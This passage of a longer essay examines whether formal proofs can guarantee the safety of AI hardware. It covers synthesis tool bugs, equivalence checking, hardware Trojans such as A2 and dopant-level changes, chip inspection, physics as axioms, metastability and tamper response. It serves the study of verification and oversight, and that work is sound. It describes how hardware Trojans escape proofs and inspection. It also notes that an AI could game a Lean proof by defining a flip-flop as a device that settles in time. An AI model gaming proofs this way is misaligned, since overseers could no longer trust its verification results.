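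In *From Rocq to Metal*, Bergeron and Gorna (2026) want to use AI in a similar way for the firmware of microcontrollers, the small processors in everyday devices. People would check the theorem statements instead of reviewing the code. This method, too, verifies software that runs on a chip.

### From small cores to AI accelerators

Work on the missing processor proofs is progressing more slowly. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) offers a single definition of the instruction set for proofs about both compilers and circuits. So far, it has been used to verify one circuit, an arithmetic unit, and verifying a complete, realistic processor is future work.

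Engineers have got further with commercial tools. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge have proved that CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's extension of Ibex, matches the behavior of a formal specification from RISC-V International for runs of any length, according to Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*. The leakage contract for Ibex relies on the assumption that the processor implements its instruction set correctly. A proof of this kind would justify that assumption, although this one concerns a different version of the processor.

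The xv6 proof can't simply be placed on top of the CHERIoT-Ibex proof, even though both projects use specifications written in Sail. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small 32-bit core for embedded devices, whereas the xv6 proof needs several cores with address-translation hardware. The tools are also an obstacle. Lööw and colleagues note that industrial tools for comparing circuits do not produce proofs that fit into a larger formal development. Anyone who combined the two results would have to trust the commercial tool as well as Rocq.

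An AI accelerator is much larger than any of these processors. The FM9001 has 16 32-bit registers, while an NVIDIA H100 has more than eight million, spread over 132 processing units. The proof need not grow in proportion, because the units are copies of one design that an engineer can verify once. But verifying that design does not cover how the units share memory, divide up work and communicate with other chips. These are also the parts in which many things happen at once, a difficulty Silver avoids because it executes one instruction at a time.

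AI may make such proofs practical, as it did for the xv6 kernel running on many interacting cores. But xv6 and the designs of Silver and Ibex are public. NVIDIA keeps the RTL of its GPUs secret, so for now only NVIDIA could attempt a proof about those GPUs.

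## How can anyone know that the chip matches the proven design?

Even if NVIDIA proved the RTL design of a GPU correct, several steps would still separate that design from the chip customers receive. The same is true of the much simpler valve controller. Each step can change the circuit, and engineers have a check for each.

| Step | What can change the circuit | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | A bug in the tool, or a different reading of the Verilog | Equivalence checking of netlist against RTL |
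| Placement and routing | A missing, crossed or extra wire | A program works out the circuit from the layout and compares it with the netlist |
| Timing closure | Engineers swap or add gates to speed up slow signals | Equivalence checking again, and timing analysis |
| Masks (the stencils for printing each layer) | Errors or additions in the pattern | Comparison of the mask with the layout file |
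| Fabrication | Dust, uneven processing, deliberate changes | Electrical tests of each chip |
| Packaging | Bad connections, or the wrong chip in the package | More electrical tests, X-rays |
| Delivery | Someone swaps or alters the chip | Seals, serial numbers, secret keys stored in the chip |

Proof can help only with the first three steps, where engineers compare one file with another.

### Bugs in synthesis tools

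Besides translating the design, a synthesis tool chooses from the components that the target chip offers, accounts for timing limits, and reworks the circuit so that it runs faster, takes up less space or uses less power (*Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound*, 2025). A mistake in any of these steps can change what the circuit does.

Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) tested four tools in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*. Their program generated random but valid Verilog designs, ran the tools on them and checked whether each netlist was equivalent to its design. Yosys, Vivado and XST produced some wrong netlists, but Quartus Prime did not. Herklotz and Wickerson reported eleven bugs to the developers, who had fixed six by the time the paper came out. Random designs contain combinations that engineers rarely write, so these counts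 don't measure how often a tool gets an ordinary design wrong. But an attacker could write RTL that looks harmless to a reviewer and triggers a known bug.

A netlist can also differ from the design without any bug, because Verilog in effect has two meanings. The standard defines how a simulator runs a design but, as Lööw (2022) explains in *Reconciling Verified-Circuit Development and Verilog Development*, leaves it to each tool how to turn the design into hardware. One of his examples contains two lines that run in this order:

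*y = tmp OR c*
*tmp = a AND b*

Suppose tmp and c are 0, and a and b both change to 1. A simulator computes y from the old value of tmp, so y is 0. A synthesis tool may treat the same lines as plain gates without memory, in which case tmp is a wire that carries a AND b, and y is 1. If y opens the valve, a proof based on the simulator's interpretation could show that the valve stays shut even though the real chip opens it. According to Lööw, commercial tools handle such mismatches inconsistently. A single tool may stop at one, warn about another and silently produce the wrong circuit for a third.

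### Checking every netlist

One remedy is to check the output each time. Suppose that the design and the netlist have the same registers with the same starting values. Let s be the contents of the registers and x the inputs. Let fᵢ(s, x) be what the design puts into register i at the next tick of the clock, and gᵢ(s, x) what the netlist puts there. An equivalence checker searches for a register i and values of s and x such that

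*fᵢ(s, x) ≠ gᵢ(s, x).*

If no combination of inputs and stored values makes the two circuits differ, they will always agree, because they start out equal and every clock tick keeps them equal. For example, the design might open the valve when "valid AND (armed OR manual)" is true, and the netlist when "(valid AND armed) OR (valid AND manual)" is true. These agree for all eight combinations of the three inputs. Larger circuits have far too many combinations to try, so the checker uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or shows that none exist.

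Engineers who do this no longer have to trust the synthesis tool, but they do have to trust the checker, and trust that it interprets Verilog the same way as the prover that verified the design. In *Lutsig*, Lööw (2021) considers a possible mismatch between these interpretations the main problem, because each tool can be correct under its own interpretation while the results do not fit together. Silver's team found the same kind of problem at the interface between their compiler and their processor.

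Some checks also do not cover every possible run. *Generation of Compiler Backends from Formal Models of Hardware* (2024) presents Lakeroad, which maps designs onto the components of an FPGA. Lakeroad checks that the design and its replacement have equal outputs after each of a fixed number of clock cycles. It runs four solvers in parallel and accepts the first answer. After the check, it writes the result as Verilog using Yosys, a tool in which Herklotz and Wickerson found bugs.

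### Verifying the tool once

The alternative is to prove the synthesis tool itself correct, as Lööw did for Lutsig, a Verilog compiler for a class of FPGAs. Its theorem, slightly simplified, is that if Lutsig accepts a design V and produces a netlist N, then for any inputs and any number of clock cycles n,

*the visible registers of N after n cycles = the visible registers of V after n cycles.*

Verilog lets a designer mark a bit as "don't care", and for such bits the theorem guarantees only that N behaves in one of the ways V allows. The theorem holds only if V runs without errors and does not mix two kinds of assignment to the same variable.

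The theorem can be combined with a proof about V, and the result then no longer depends on the definition of Verilog, just as it no longer depended on Silver's instruction set. The trusted computing base then contains only the specification, the definition of a netlist and the proof assistant, HOL4. Lööw has not yet proved that his definition of Verilog matches the official standard, but a mismatch would not invalidate a theorem about the netlist.

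Lutsig's last step uses the other method to fit the gates into lookup tables, the FPGA components that store an output for every combination of a few inputs. An unverified program chooses the tables. A SAT solver then shows that each table matches the gates it replaces, and HOL4 turns the solver's result into a HOL4 proof. Engineers could therefore switch to a better program for choosing tables without verifying it.

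However, Lutsig accepts only a small part of Verilog. The first version handled single-module designs, and its operators were AND, OR, NOT, equality and addition. Lööw tested it on a circuit that averages the last four inputs, and because Lutsig had neither division nor shifting, he divided by four by moving each bit separately. The 2022 version adds a common way of describing circuits without memory and rejects the two-line example above. Rejecting a design is always safe because the theorem covers only designs that Lutsig accepts, and Lööw points out that even a compiler that rejected everything would be correct.

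Lutsig's circuits can be very inefficient. Its averaging circuit used 32 lookup tables, compared with 29 for Vivado, a commercial tool. But for a design generated from a short C program that adds numbers in a loop, Lutsig's circuit used 1,087, compared with Vivado's 59. That inefficiency would be unacceptable in a GPU, so equivalence checking is the realistic choice for large chips for now.

### Placement, routing and timing

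Lutsig's proof ends at the netlist. An unverified program then writes the netlist out as Verilog, and Lööw used Vivado to place the components, route the wires and produce the file that configures the FPGA. He expected one could also check each result of these steps, as Lutsig does for its lookup tables, but had not looked into it in detail. The 2022 version still relied on Vivado. There seems to be no mechanically verified tool for placement, routing or timing that engineers could use on a real design.

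The software that does placement and routing is unverified, but this matters less because a separate program can check its output. The checker works out from the shapes in the layout which transistors they form and how the wires connect them, then compares the result with the netlist. The checker is also unverified, but a company can run two from different suppliers, and an error would then get through only if both missed it.

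Timing is harder to settle because it depends on physics. To check that every signal settles before the next tick, a timing tool adds up the delays on each path between two registers:

*register delay + gate delays + wire delays + setup time ≤ clock period.*

The setup time is how long a signal must be steady before the clock tick. At a billion ticks a second, the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds. A path with delays of 60, 700 and 150 picoseconds and a setup time of 50 needs 960 picoseconds, which leaves 40 to spare. (The tool also checks that no signal arrives too early, since it could then overwrite a value that the next register is still storing.) If a path is too slow, engineers change its gates and repeat the equivalence check.

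One could easily prove that the tool adds the delays correctly. But the delays come from the factory's measurements and models of its transistors, which hold only within a certain range of temperatures and voltages. The Plundervolt attack worked by taking the processor's voltage outside that range.

### What a factory could add

Tests after fabrication are good at finding defects, such as a broken wire, because a defect usually spoils many results. They are poor at finding a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. For example, if an added circuit does nothing until a particular 64-bit number appears, a tester who tried a billion random numbers a second for a year would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of activating the circuit.

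A Trojan of that kind consists of ordinary logic, so it would at least appear in a netlist of the altered chip. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a processor with a Trojan that would not appear there. The Trojan is about as small as a single logic gate and uses a capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. The charge normally leaks away, but if a program makes the wire switch often enough, the capacitor fills up and changes a bit that controls the program's privileges. A netlist has only 0s and 1s, so it cannot represent charge building up slowly. A proof about the netlist would therefore miss the Trojan even if someone had told the prover where to look.

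Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, proposed a change to a chip that adds no components. Dopants are impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. By changing the dopants in a few transistors, a factory can make a gate give the same output whatever its inputs, while every wire still matches the layout. The researchers applied this to a random number generator based on one of Intel's. The modified generator's output was much easier to guess but still passed the usual statistical tests. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that such changes, though hard to see, can be revealed with an electron microscope.

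### Photographing the chip

The direct way to look for Trojans is to open the chip and compare it with the layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the layout files so that they no longer matched the finished chips. A second team photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to look for differences. The second team found 37 of the changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip.

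The inspection also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells (small groups of transistors), or roughly one in 3,000. People can check 500 alarms by hand, but at the same rate a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000. The chips that train large AI models are also made with much finer processes than 28 nanometres, and inspectors would miss more on them if the trend in the misses continues.

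This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contains a Trojan that the inspectors would recognise, and they take apart n chips chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.*

If one chip in a hundred has been altered, inspecting 300 destructively gives a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one, but if only one chip in a delivery of 10,000 has been altered, the chance is 3 per cent. How well sampling works therefore depends on when the attacker makes the change. A factory prints all the chips in a batch from the same masks, so a Trojan in the masks ends up in every chip. Inspecting a few chips is then enough, unless the change is too subtle to see, in which case inspecting more hardly helps. Sampling will probably miss a single chip swapped during delivery.

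Non-destructive methods would let a buyer inspect the chips that go into use. Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and colleagues (2017), in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*, used X-rays from a particle accelerator to image part of an Intel processor in three dimensions, with details down to about 15 nanometres. However, they imaged a tiny piece cut out of the chip, and X-raying a whole processor at that resolution would take far too long. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2023) describes a much cheaper method in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a suitable camera can image the circuitry through the back of a chip already on a circuit board. The images can show whether the large blocks are in the right places, but they are far too coarse to show individual transistors in a modern chip, so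 this method would miss something like A2.

### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson treats this difficulty as an objection to the whole approach. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that parties who distrust each other could rely on a proof because anyone can check it. Dickson imagines a DNA synthesiser that comes with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. Anyone may be able to check the reasoning, but to confirm that the proof describes the actual machine, they would need its detailed plans and would have to take it apart down to its smallest components, and even that might not be enough. Giving inspectors this access would create new security risks, and people who use an AI over the internet have no machine in front of them to inspect. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need "intensive, continuous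 physical inspections", which he doubts that AI companies would accept.

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this. They write that "provably protected manufacturing" and a record of where the chip has been since can prevent attacks like A2. They also propose "Design for Transparency", in which inspectors can check the chips and sensors are guaranteed to detect physical changes above a certain level.

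Protected manufacturing would use provable contracts to control the machines that make masks and print chips, so that a dishonest employee could not slip in an extra capacitor. But those machines also contain chips, which came from an earlier factory. The chain has to begin with equipment that nobody has proved anything about, and someone would have to inspect it by ordinary means.

Records of a chip's history help most against swaps during delivery, which sampling is bad at catching. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro suggested keeping trustworthy data on how a component was made, where it has been and how it has been maintained, but he acknowledged that today's record-keeping is open to corruption. Digital signatures make a record harder to alter later, but a factory that adds a Trojan can still put a valid signature on a false record. Similarly, a secret key inside the chip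 can show a distant customer which chip is responding, but not how that chip is wired.

Design for Transparency is the most promising of the three because it concerns the object itself. Tegmark and Omohundro don't say how to do it. A designer might leave no empty space where an extra component could fit, or use larger transistors for the parts that matter most. Puschner and colleagues' results suggest that larger features make changes easier to find. But 40 test changes, none made by a real attacker, cannot support the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want, which would require showing that every harmful change is large enough for the sensors to detect. Becker and colleagues' Trojan is a reason to doubt that every harmful change is that large.

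Dickson is therefore right that the proof does not show that a given chip matches the design, but "continuous" seems too strong. Apart from wear, a circuit doesn't change on its own, so one good inspection remains valid as long as nobody can get at the chip. After that inspection, the owner needs guards or tamper sensors more than further inspections. This doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner. The regulator would also need the layout file to compare with the chip, and that file is among the most valuable secrets of a company like NVIDIA.

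The objection is more serious for a GPU than for a small chip that only checks proofs. If only the valve or the DNA synthesiser requires a proof before it operates, the inspector has to examine the small chip that checks the proof. Its makers could publish the design and use an old 65- or 90-nanometre process, since a proof checker doesn't need to be fast. If the GPU itself requires a proof, a Trojan almost anywhere in it might bypass the check, so the inspector would have to compare billions of transistors with a secret layout. No published comparison has shown that inspectors can reliably find small changes at that scale.

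## Can the laws of physics serve as axioms in a proof about a device?

A timing tool can add up a circuit's delays correctly and still be wrong about the chip, because the delays come from measurements. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a more certain basis for their proofs. To show that a harm is impossible in Tegmark's strong sense, meaning that physics forbids it, a proof must include the laws of physics among its axioms, the statements it takes as given.

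The fundamental laws of physics are reliable enough to serve as axioms. But a proof about a chip would also need many facts that are less fundamental, such as how fast a transistor switches at 80 °C. Engineers know those facts from measurements, which hold only under certain conditions.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro regards mathematical proof and physical law as the only absolute guarantees, but Dickson had objected that physics has no complete set of rules to reason from. Omohundro's answer, in the discussion of Dickson's essay, went roughly like this:

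1. Physicists have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws that govern everyday conditions.
2. Applied physicists have precise models of larger things, such as fluids and elastic materials, and each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. Experiments and formal arguments connect these models to the fundamental laws.
3. Researchers are translating the models into proof assistants such as Lean.
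4. AI will soon do much of the translating and proving, quickly and cheaply.

For the first step he relies on the physicist Sean Carroll's paper *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Its subject is what Carroll calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, meaning it is accurate up to a certain energy whatever happens above it, much as the equations for flowing water work without including molecules. The range in which such a theory applies is known, and Carroll argues that once physicists have tested it there, they can be confident that it will stay accurate in that range. A new particle that noticeably affected ordinary matter should also have turned up in collider experiments, which have thoroughly explored energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts,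 while breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10 electronvolts.

Carroll concludes only that "one particular level in one limited regime is now understood". He does not claim that physics is nearly finished, or that anyone can use the Core Theory to predict what larger objects will do.

Omohundro thinks that people can often prove things about larger objects without simulating them. His example is an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Let m be the mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting position and v the velocity. Newton's law gives

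*m · dv/dt = −k · x.*

The energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, because its rate of change is v · (m · dv/dt + kx), and the law makes the part in brackets zero. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² is at most E, and so at all times

*|x| ≤ √(2E/k).*

If a weight on a spring has one joule of energy and the spring's stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting position. This is the kind of result that Tegmark and Omohundro want. It holds even with friction, which only removes energy. But the equation doesn't account for somebody pushing the weight or the spring breaking.

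### Sound abstractions

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more careful version of the idea. Level 4 of their ranking requires a proof that the world model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics, an approach they call "very ambitious".

Their definition compares a detailed model with a simpler one. The detailed model has a set of states, X, and a rule, f, which gives the probabilities of the next state. The simpler model has its own states, A, and its own rule, g. A relation, a, links each detailed state to the simple states that describe it. The simpler model is a sound abstraction if

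*f followed by a is covered by a followed by g.*

Any detailed state of the device has a simple description, and so does the state it changes into under the laws of physics. Starting from the first description, the simpler model must always allow the second as an outcome. It may also allow outcomes that never happen.

An inverter is a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose the physics of its transistors guarantees an output above 0.9 volts for any input below 0.4, and an output below 0.1 for any input above 0.6. If voltages below 0.4 count as 0 and voltages above 0.6 count as 1, the digital model agrees with the physics for every input in those ranges. For example, an input of 0.3 volts, which counts as 0, might give an output of 0.95, which counts as 1. Voltages from 0.4 to 0.6 have no digital value, so the designer must separately prove that no wire is in that range when the next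 gate reads it.

Sound abstractions can be stacked. If a gate model covers everything the transistor model allows, and a processor model covers everything the gate model allows, then the processor model covers everything the transistors can do. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to divide the work this way, much as scientists describe fluids in terms of molecules, molecules in terms of atoms, and atoms in terms of particles, but they still expect the computation to be immense.

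They also put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because an engineer can write an excellent model of an aircraft without proving that it follows from the laws of physics.

The proof must also show that the system never leaves the domain in which the theories are accurate. This is easy for the Core Theory. The Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach about 10¹³ electronvolts, and Omohundro thinks physics itself can put limits on the time and energy an AI would need to leave the theory's domain. Someone in the discussion pointed out that cosmic rays can have very high energies. Omohundro replied that most fall between 10⁶ and 10⁹ electronvolts, and that an adversary would find the rare, more powerful ones extremely hard to produce. Cosmic rays do flip bits in chips. Physicists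 understand the processes involved well, but digital models leave them out.

The condition is much harder to meet for a transistor model. If the model holds between 0 and 85 °C, an attacker can push the chip outside that range with a heat gun. The Plundervolt attack used software alone to push a processor outside its safe voltage range. A proof about a chip that starts from a transistor model holds only within that model's narrow domain, however wide the domain of the Core Theory is.

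### Symbols and starting conditions

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the world. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations of what an AI system does over short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check every reachable state in part of the landing system's design. The check ruled out certain design errors, but it did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

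Dickson is right that a proof applies only to a model of the device, and Paulson accepts this, but a model that included more physics could also cover the short circuit.

He also argues that a prover who knew all the laws would still need to know the system's initial state. To prove a new virus harmless, somebody would need extremely detailed data about the human body. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, about a millionth of a brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. They would infer those facts from data and allow for uncertainty. Dickson complains that they propose no solution beyond this.

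This is a strong objection to a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make anything harmful. It is weaker against a proof about a chip, because engineers design chips so that nobody needs to know where every atom is, as long as each transistor is within its tolerance. Resetting a chip puts it into a known state. The inverter turns any input below 0.4 volts into an output above 0.9, so a small voltage error shrinks at each gate instead of growing, as a small disturbance would in the weather.

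Someone still has to establish that every transistor is within its tolerance and that the factory added no others. The laws of physics can't establish this, because they apply equally to chips with and without a hardware Trojan.

### Would the simulated water freeze?

Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind the forum where Dickson's essay appeared, said he would bet at pretty high odds against Carroll's claim. His more important objection was that engineers have no good general method for working up from fundamental physics, level by level, to the things people build. They make different simplifying assumptions for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors. Most of the time they fit the higher-level model to measurements, and it often predicts better than one built up from basic principles. Where they have no good model, they overengineer the product to dampen the effects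 they cannot describe.

Habryka argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure, where it forms unusual kinds of ice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, defended the narrower claim that water simulated from the known fundamental laws, without approximations and on an impossibly powerful computer, would freeze at the right temperature. He argued that gravity and the weak force make no difference to freezing, and that the strong force matters only because it produces atomic nuclei and their properties. This leaves nuclei, electrons and light, which quantum electrodynamics describes. Physicists have measured one of that theory's constants in two very different ways, and the results agree to one part in 100 million. It would be hard to think of a new effect that changed how water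 behaves but appeared in none of these precise experiments.

Byrnes also thinks that physicists generally know what they leave out. For example, they ignore the gravitational attraction between molecules when calculating a freezing point because they know it is far too weak to matter.

One of Byrnes's examples applies directly to chips. A semiconductor's band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. For decades, the main practical way of calculating it from first principles gave values that were too small. Byrnes takes this as a sign of honesty, because physicists could have adjusted the method until it gave the right answer but didn't. The example also shows why chip makers rely on measurement. Simple versions of the method put silicon's band gap about half an electronvolt too low. By the standard formula, an error of that size changes the calculated number of free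 electrons in pure silicon at room temperature by a factor of more than 10,000. Newer methods are better, but a proof would need a guaranteed limit on their error, which a good record doesn't provide.

Habryka predicted that the need to consult measurements at several levels would be "the death of anything like formal verification". Byrnes replied that he probably agreed about formal verification and was defending only the point about fundamental physics. So they disagreed mainly about whether the basic laws are complete, rather than whether anyone can use them to prove things about a machine.

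Habryka's prediction seems too pessimistic for devices. A proof can assume measured facts at any level of physical description and still be valid. But his argument counts heavily against a proof whose only physical assumptions are the fundamental laws, because nobody knows how to derive a transistor's behavior from those laws without measuring transistors.

Another commenter used the example of a ship that loses power and hits something to show how hard it is to choose a model's level of detail. Proving from basic physics that the power will stay on is hopeless. Proving it from a circuit diagram is trivial, because power sources in circuit diagrams never fail. A useful model would need a level of detail between these two, and its author would have to know from experience how power supplies fail.

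### A flip-flop that takes too long

Metastability is a physical effect that can occur in any chip that receives signals from outside. It shows what happens when a proof does start from physics.

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit of a register. At each tick of the clock it samples its input and holds that value until the next tick. In an RTL design the value is always 0 or 1. But a network signal carrying the operator's order to the valve controller does not follow the controller's clock, so it can change just as the flip-flop samples it. The flip-flop may then hover between 0 and 1 for a while. If it has not settled when other circuits read it, one may read 0 and another 1, and part of the controller will act as if a message had arrived while another part acts as if it had not.

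Inside the flip-flop, two inverters drive each other, and at one exact voltage they balance, like a pencil standing on its tip. Let v be the distance from that voltage. The further the circuit is from balance, the faster it moves away:

*dv/dt = v/τ, and therefore v(t) = v₀ · e^(t/τ).*

Here v₀ is the distance at the start, and τ is a short time that depends on the transistors. If the output counts as settled once v reaches V, it is still unsettled after a time t when v₀ is less than V · e^(−t/τ). If v₀ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to V, the chance that the output is still unsettled is e^(−t/τ).

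Now suppose that the clock ticks fc times a second and the input changes fd times a second, at random moments. Let T be the length of the window around each tick in which a change upsets the flip-flop. A fraction T · fc of the changes falls within a window, so there are T · fc · fd · e^(−t/τ) failures a second. The mean time between failures is

*e^(t/τ) / (T · fc · fd).*

If τ and T are both 20 picoseconds, the clock runs at one gigahertz and the input changes 100 million times a second, then two per cent of the changes, or two million a second, upset the flip-flop. A failure occurs about every four minutes if other circuits read the output after 400 picoseconds, and about every 3,700 years if they wait 800 picoseconds.

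No design eliminates the problem. Suppose an input change well before the tick leaves the output at 1 volt, and a change well after it leaves the output at 0. According to the equations for circuits, the output voltage at any fixed later time varies continuously with when the input changes. As the change moves from early to late, that voltage must therefore pass through every value between 1 and 0, including half a volt. However long the other circuits wait, a change at some moment would still leave the output between 0 and 1 volt. The engineer Leonard Marino proved a general version of this in *General Theory of Metastable Operation* (1981). Designers can make a circuit wait until the flip-flop has settled, but then they cannot guarantee how long it will wait.

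So a designer who takes the physics of circuits as axioms cannot prove that the register always holds 0 or 1 by the next tick, because the axioms imply that it sometimes won't. The digital model is a sound abstraction only if it includes a third value, "undecided". The designer can then hope to prove that this value is very unlikely to last.

Even that probability depends on more than physics. The equation for v contains no chance, so the probability comes from an assumption about starting conditions, that the input changes at random moments. An attacker who could place each change within one picosecond of the worst moment, instead of anywhere in the 1,000 picoseconds between ticks, would raise the failure rate about a thousandfold and reduce the 3,700 years to less than four. The value of τ is also measured, and it varies with conditions such as the supply voltage. If τ rises from 20 to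 25 picoseconds, the 3,700 years fall to 15 months.

In practice engineers manage the problem well, usually by putting two or more flip-flops in a row to give the signal more time to settle. With a τ of 20 picoseconds, each extra 100 picoseconds multiplies the time between failures by about 150. But a data centre with a million flip-flops like the one that fails every 3,700 years would have a failure about every 33 hours. A designer can make the risk from random signals as small as anyone wants, but the guarantee is then a failure rate that holds under certain conditions, rather than the "always" of the RTL design.

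### The dispute of the 1980s

Philosophers and computer scientists were debating proofs about physical machines long before anyone applied the debate to AI. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper *The Limits of Correctness* opens with an incident from 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Smith argued that every program depends on a model of the world. A proof can show that a program meets a specification written in terms of that model, but it cannot show that the model fits the world.

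In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer distinguished abstract machines from physical ones. The axiom that x holds 5 after the instruction "set x to 5" is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a physical machine it is a claim about cause and effect, which experience can support but never prove. (Rowhammer later provided a counterexample.) Any conclusion about a physical machine derived from such an axiom is therefore only as certain as the evidence for the axiom. Cohn made a similar point about Viper around the same time.

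Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, calling it ill-informed and accusing him of misunderstanding program verification. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in 1989, warning against confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. He saw the question as one about applied mathematics in general. People accept the use of mathematics in building bridges, for example, even though a bridge is not an equation. Paulson later gave Fetzer a similar reply.

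Fetzer's critics in the 1980s accepted that a proof stops at a model of the machine, and relied on other evidence for the rest. Omohundro wants to extend the model down to the Core Theory, where the evidence is best. If somebody proved every step from there up to the valve, the remaining physical assumptions would be the Core Theory and the arrangement of matter in and around the chip. Fetzer would still be right that the result wasn't certain, but a manufacturing fault in the valve controller, such as a missing wire, would be much more likely than a failure of the Core Theory. Doubting that anyone can prove all the steps, or check the arrangement, is therefore a stronger objection to Omohundro than pointing out that physics is an empirical science.

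### Physics in Lean

Very few of those steps exist in a form that a proof assistant can check. According to *Lean4Physics* (2025), a physics library is harder to start than a mathematical one because mathematicians can begin from definitions, while physics rests mainly on rules found by experiment. The paper's library therefore begins with a system of units, which lets proofs calculate with physical quantities and take their derivatives, and the rest of the library is built on that system.

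*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes Physlib, a library meant to do for physics what Mathlib, which has about 289,000 theorems, does for mathematics. Physlib covers some basic electromagnetism and parts of quantum field theory, string theory and quantum information. Formalising physics has already exposed mistakes. For example, a stability condition in a widely cited 2006 paper on an extension of the Standard Model missed some edge cases.

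The Core Theory itself is far from being formalised. Krippendorf and colleagues report that researchers, with help from AI, have formalised a quantum field in four dimensions and proved that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. But it is a free field, whose particles never interact, and a chip depends on interactions between particles. Giving the theory of the strong force a rigorous mathematical foundation is an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. Physicists can calculate extremely accurately with the Core Theory, but they mostly use approximations without proven limits on their error. Omohundro's "complete formal understanding" is therefore too strong if "formal" means usable by a proof checker.

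A proof about a device doesn't have to start from the most fundamental laws of physics, though. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend that each project start from whatever equations suit its question. Others can connect those equations to deeper theories later. For a chip, this would mean starting from equations for transistors.

There seems to be no such work in Lean yet. Krippendorf and colleagues review projects in areas including optical systems, special relativity, thermodynamics and chemical physics (Omohundro's example), but they mention no transistor, flip-flop or other electronic device. They do cite proofs about floating-point arithmetic in commercial processors, but those proofs concern digital logic and assume that the gates work.

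Lean lets a user introduce a physical assumption in two ways. The user can write it into the theorem as a hypothesis, as in "if the flip-flop obeys this equation, then ...", or declare it as an axiom, which Lean then accepts everywhere without proof. Krippendorf and colleagues discourage declaring axioms because axioms can contradict each other. Suppose one engineer declares that every flip-flop settles within 400 picoseconds, as digital designers assume, and another declares the continuous equations for circuits, which imply that some flip-flop will take longer. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would then accept both a proof that the valve never opens without an order and a proof that it does.

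The same assumption is harmless as a hypothesis. The theorem then has the form "if the transistors obey these equations, within these limits, then the valve stays shut". Lean cannot check whether the chip and its surroundings meet these conditions, so an engineer who wants to use the theorem must check them.

Writing the hypotheses down would still be useful. Physicists rarely record exactly how large an approximation's error can be and over what range the approximation holds, and formalising their work would force them to. An engineer needs both facts to work out how far a chip can heat up, or its voltage fall, before a proof about it no longer applies.

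Omohundro expects AI to formalize all scientific and engineering knowledge quickly. AI is fast at proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But Krippendorf and colleagues find AI weaker at choosing definitions, and Lean cannot check whether a definition is the intended one. They describe a common failure in which a theorem is named after a physical law, but its proof only unfolds a definition that already contains the result. Asked to prove that flip-flops settle in time, an AI could define a flip-flop as a device that settles in time, and Lean would accept the proof.

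## Can tamper detection and key erasure make a chip's compliance provable?

A chip that matches its proven design may stop matching it once somebody opens the package. Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is tamper response, in which sensors detect the intrusion and the device immediately erases its cryptographic keys (zeroization). Without the keys, the device can no longer decrypt its data or sign messages, so the intruder gains little by opening it.

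Tamper response makes physical attacks much harder, and engineers have proved useful theorems about a device that has it. But the theorems assume that the sensors detect the attack and the erasure works. Nobody has proved either assumption, and even a perfect erasure wouldn't show that the chip had computed correctly beforehand.

### Inside the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server and went on sale in 1997, is a well-documented example. It is a small computer in a sealed package, with a 66-megahertz processor and its own memory. IBM (2000) said a later model kept its secrets "despite most foreseeable physical or logical attack".

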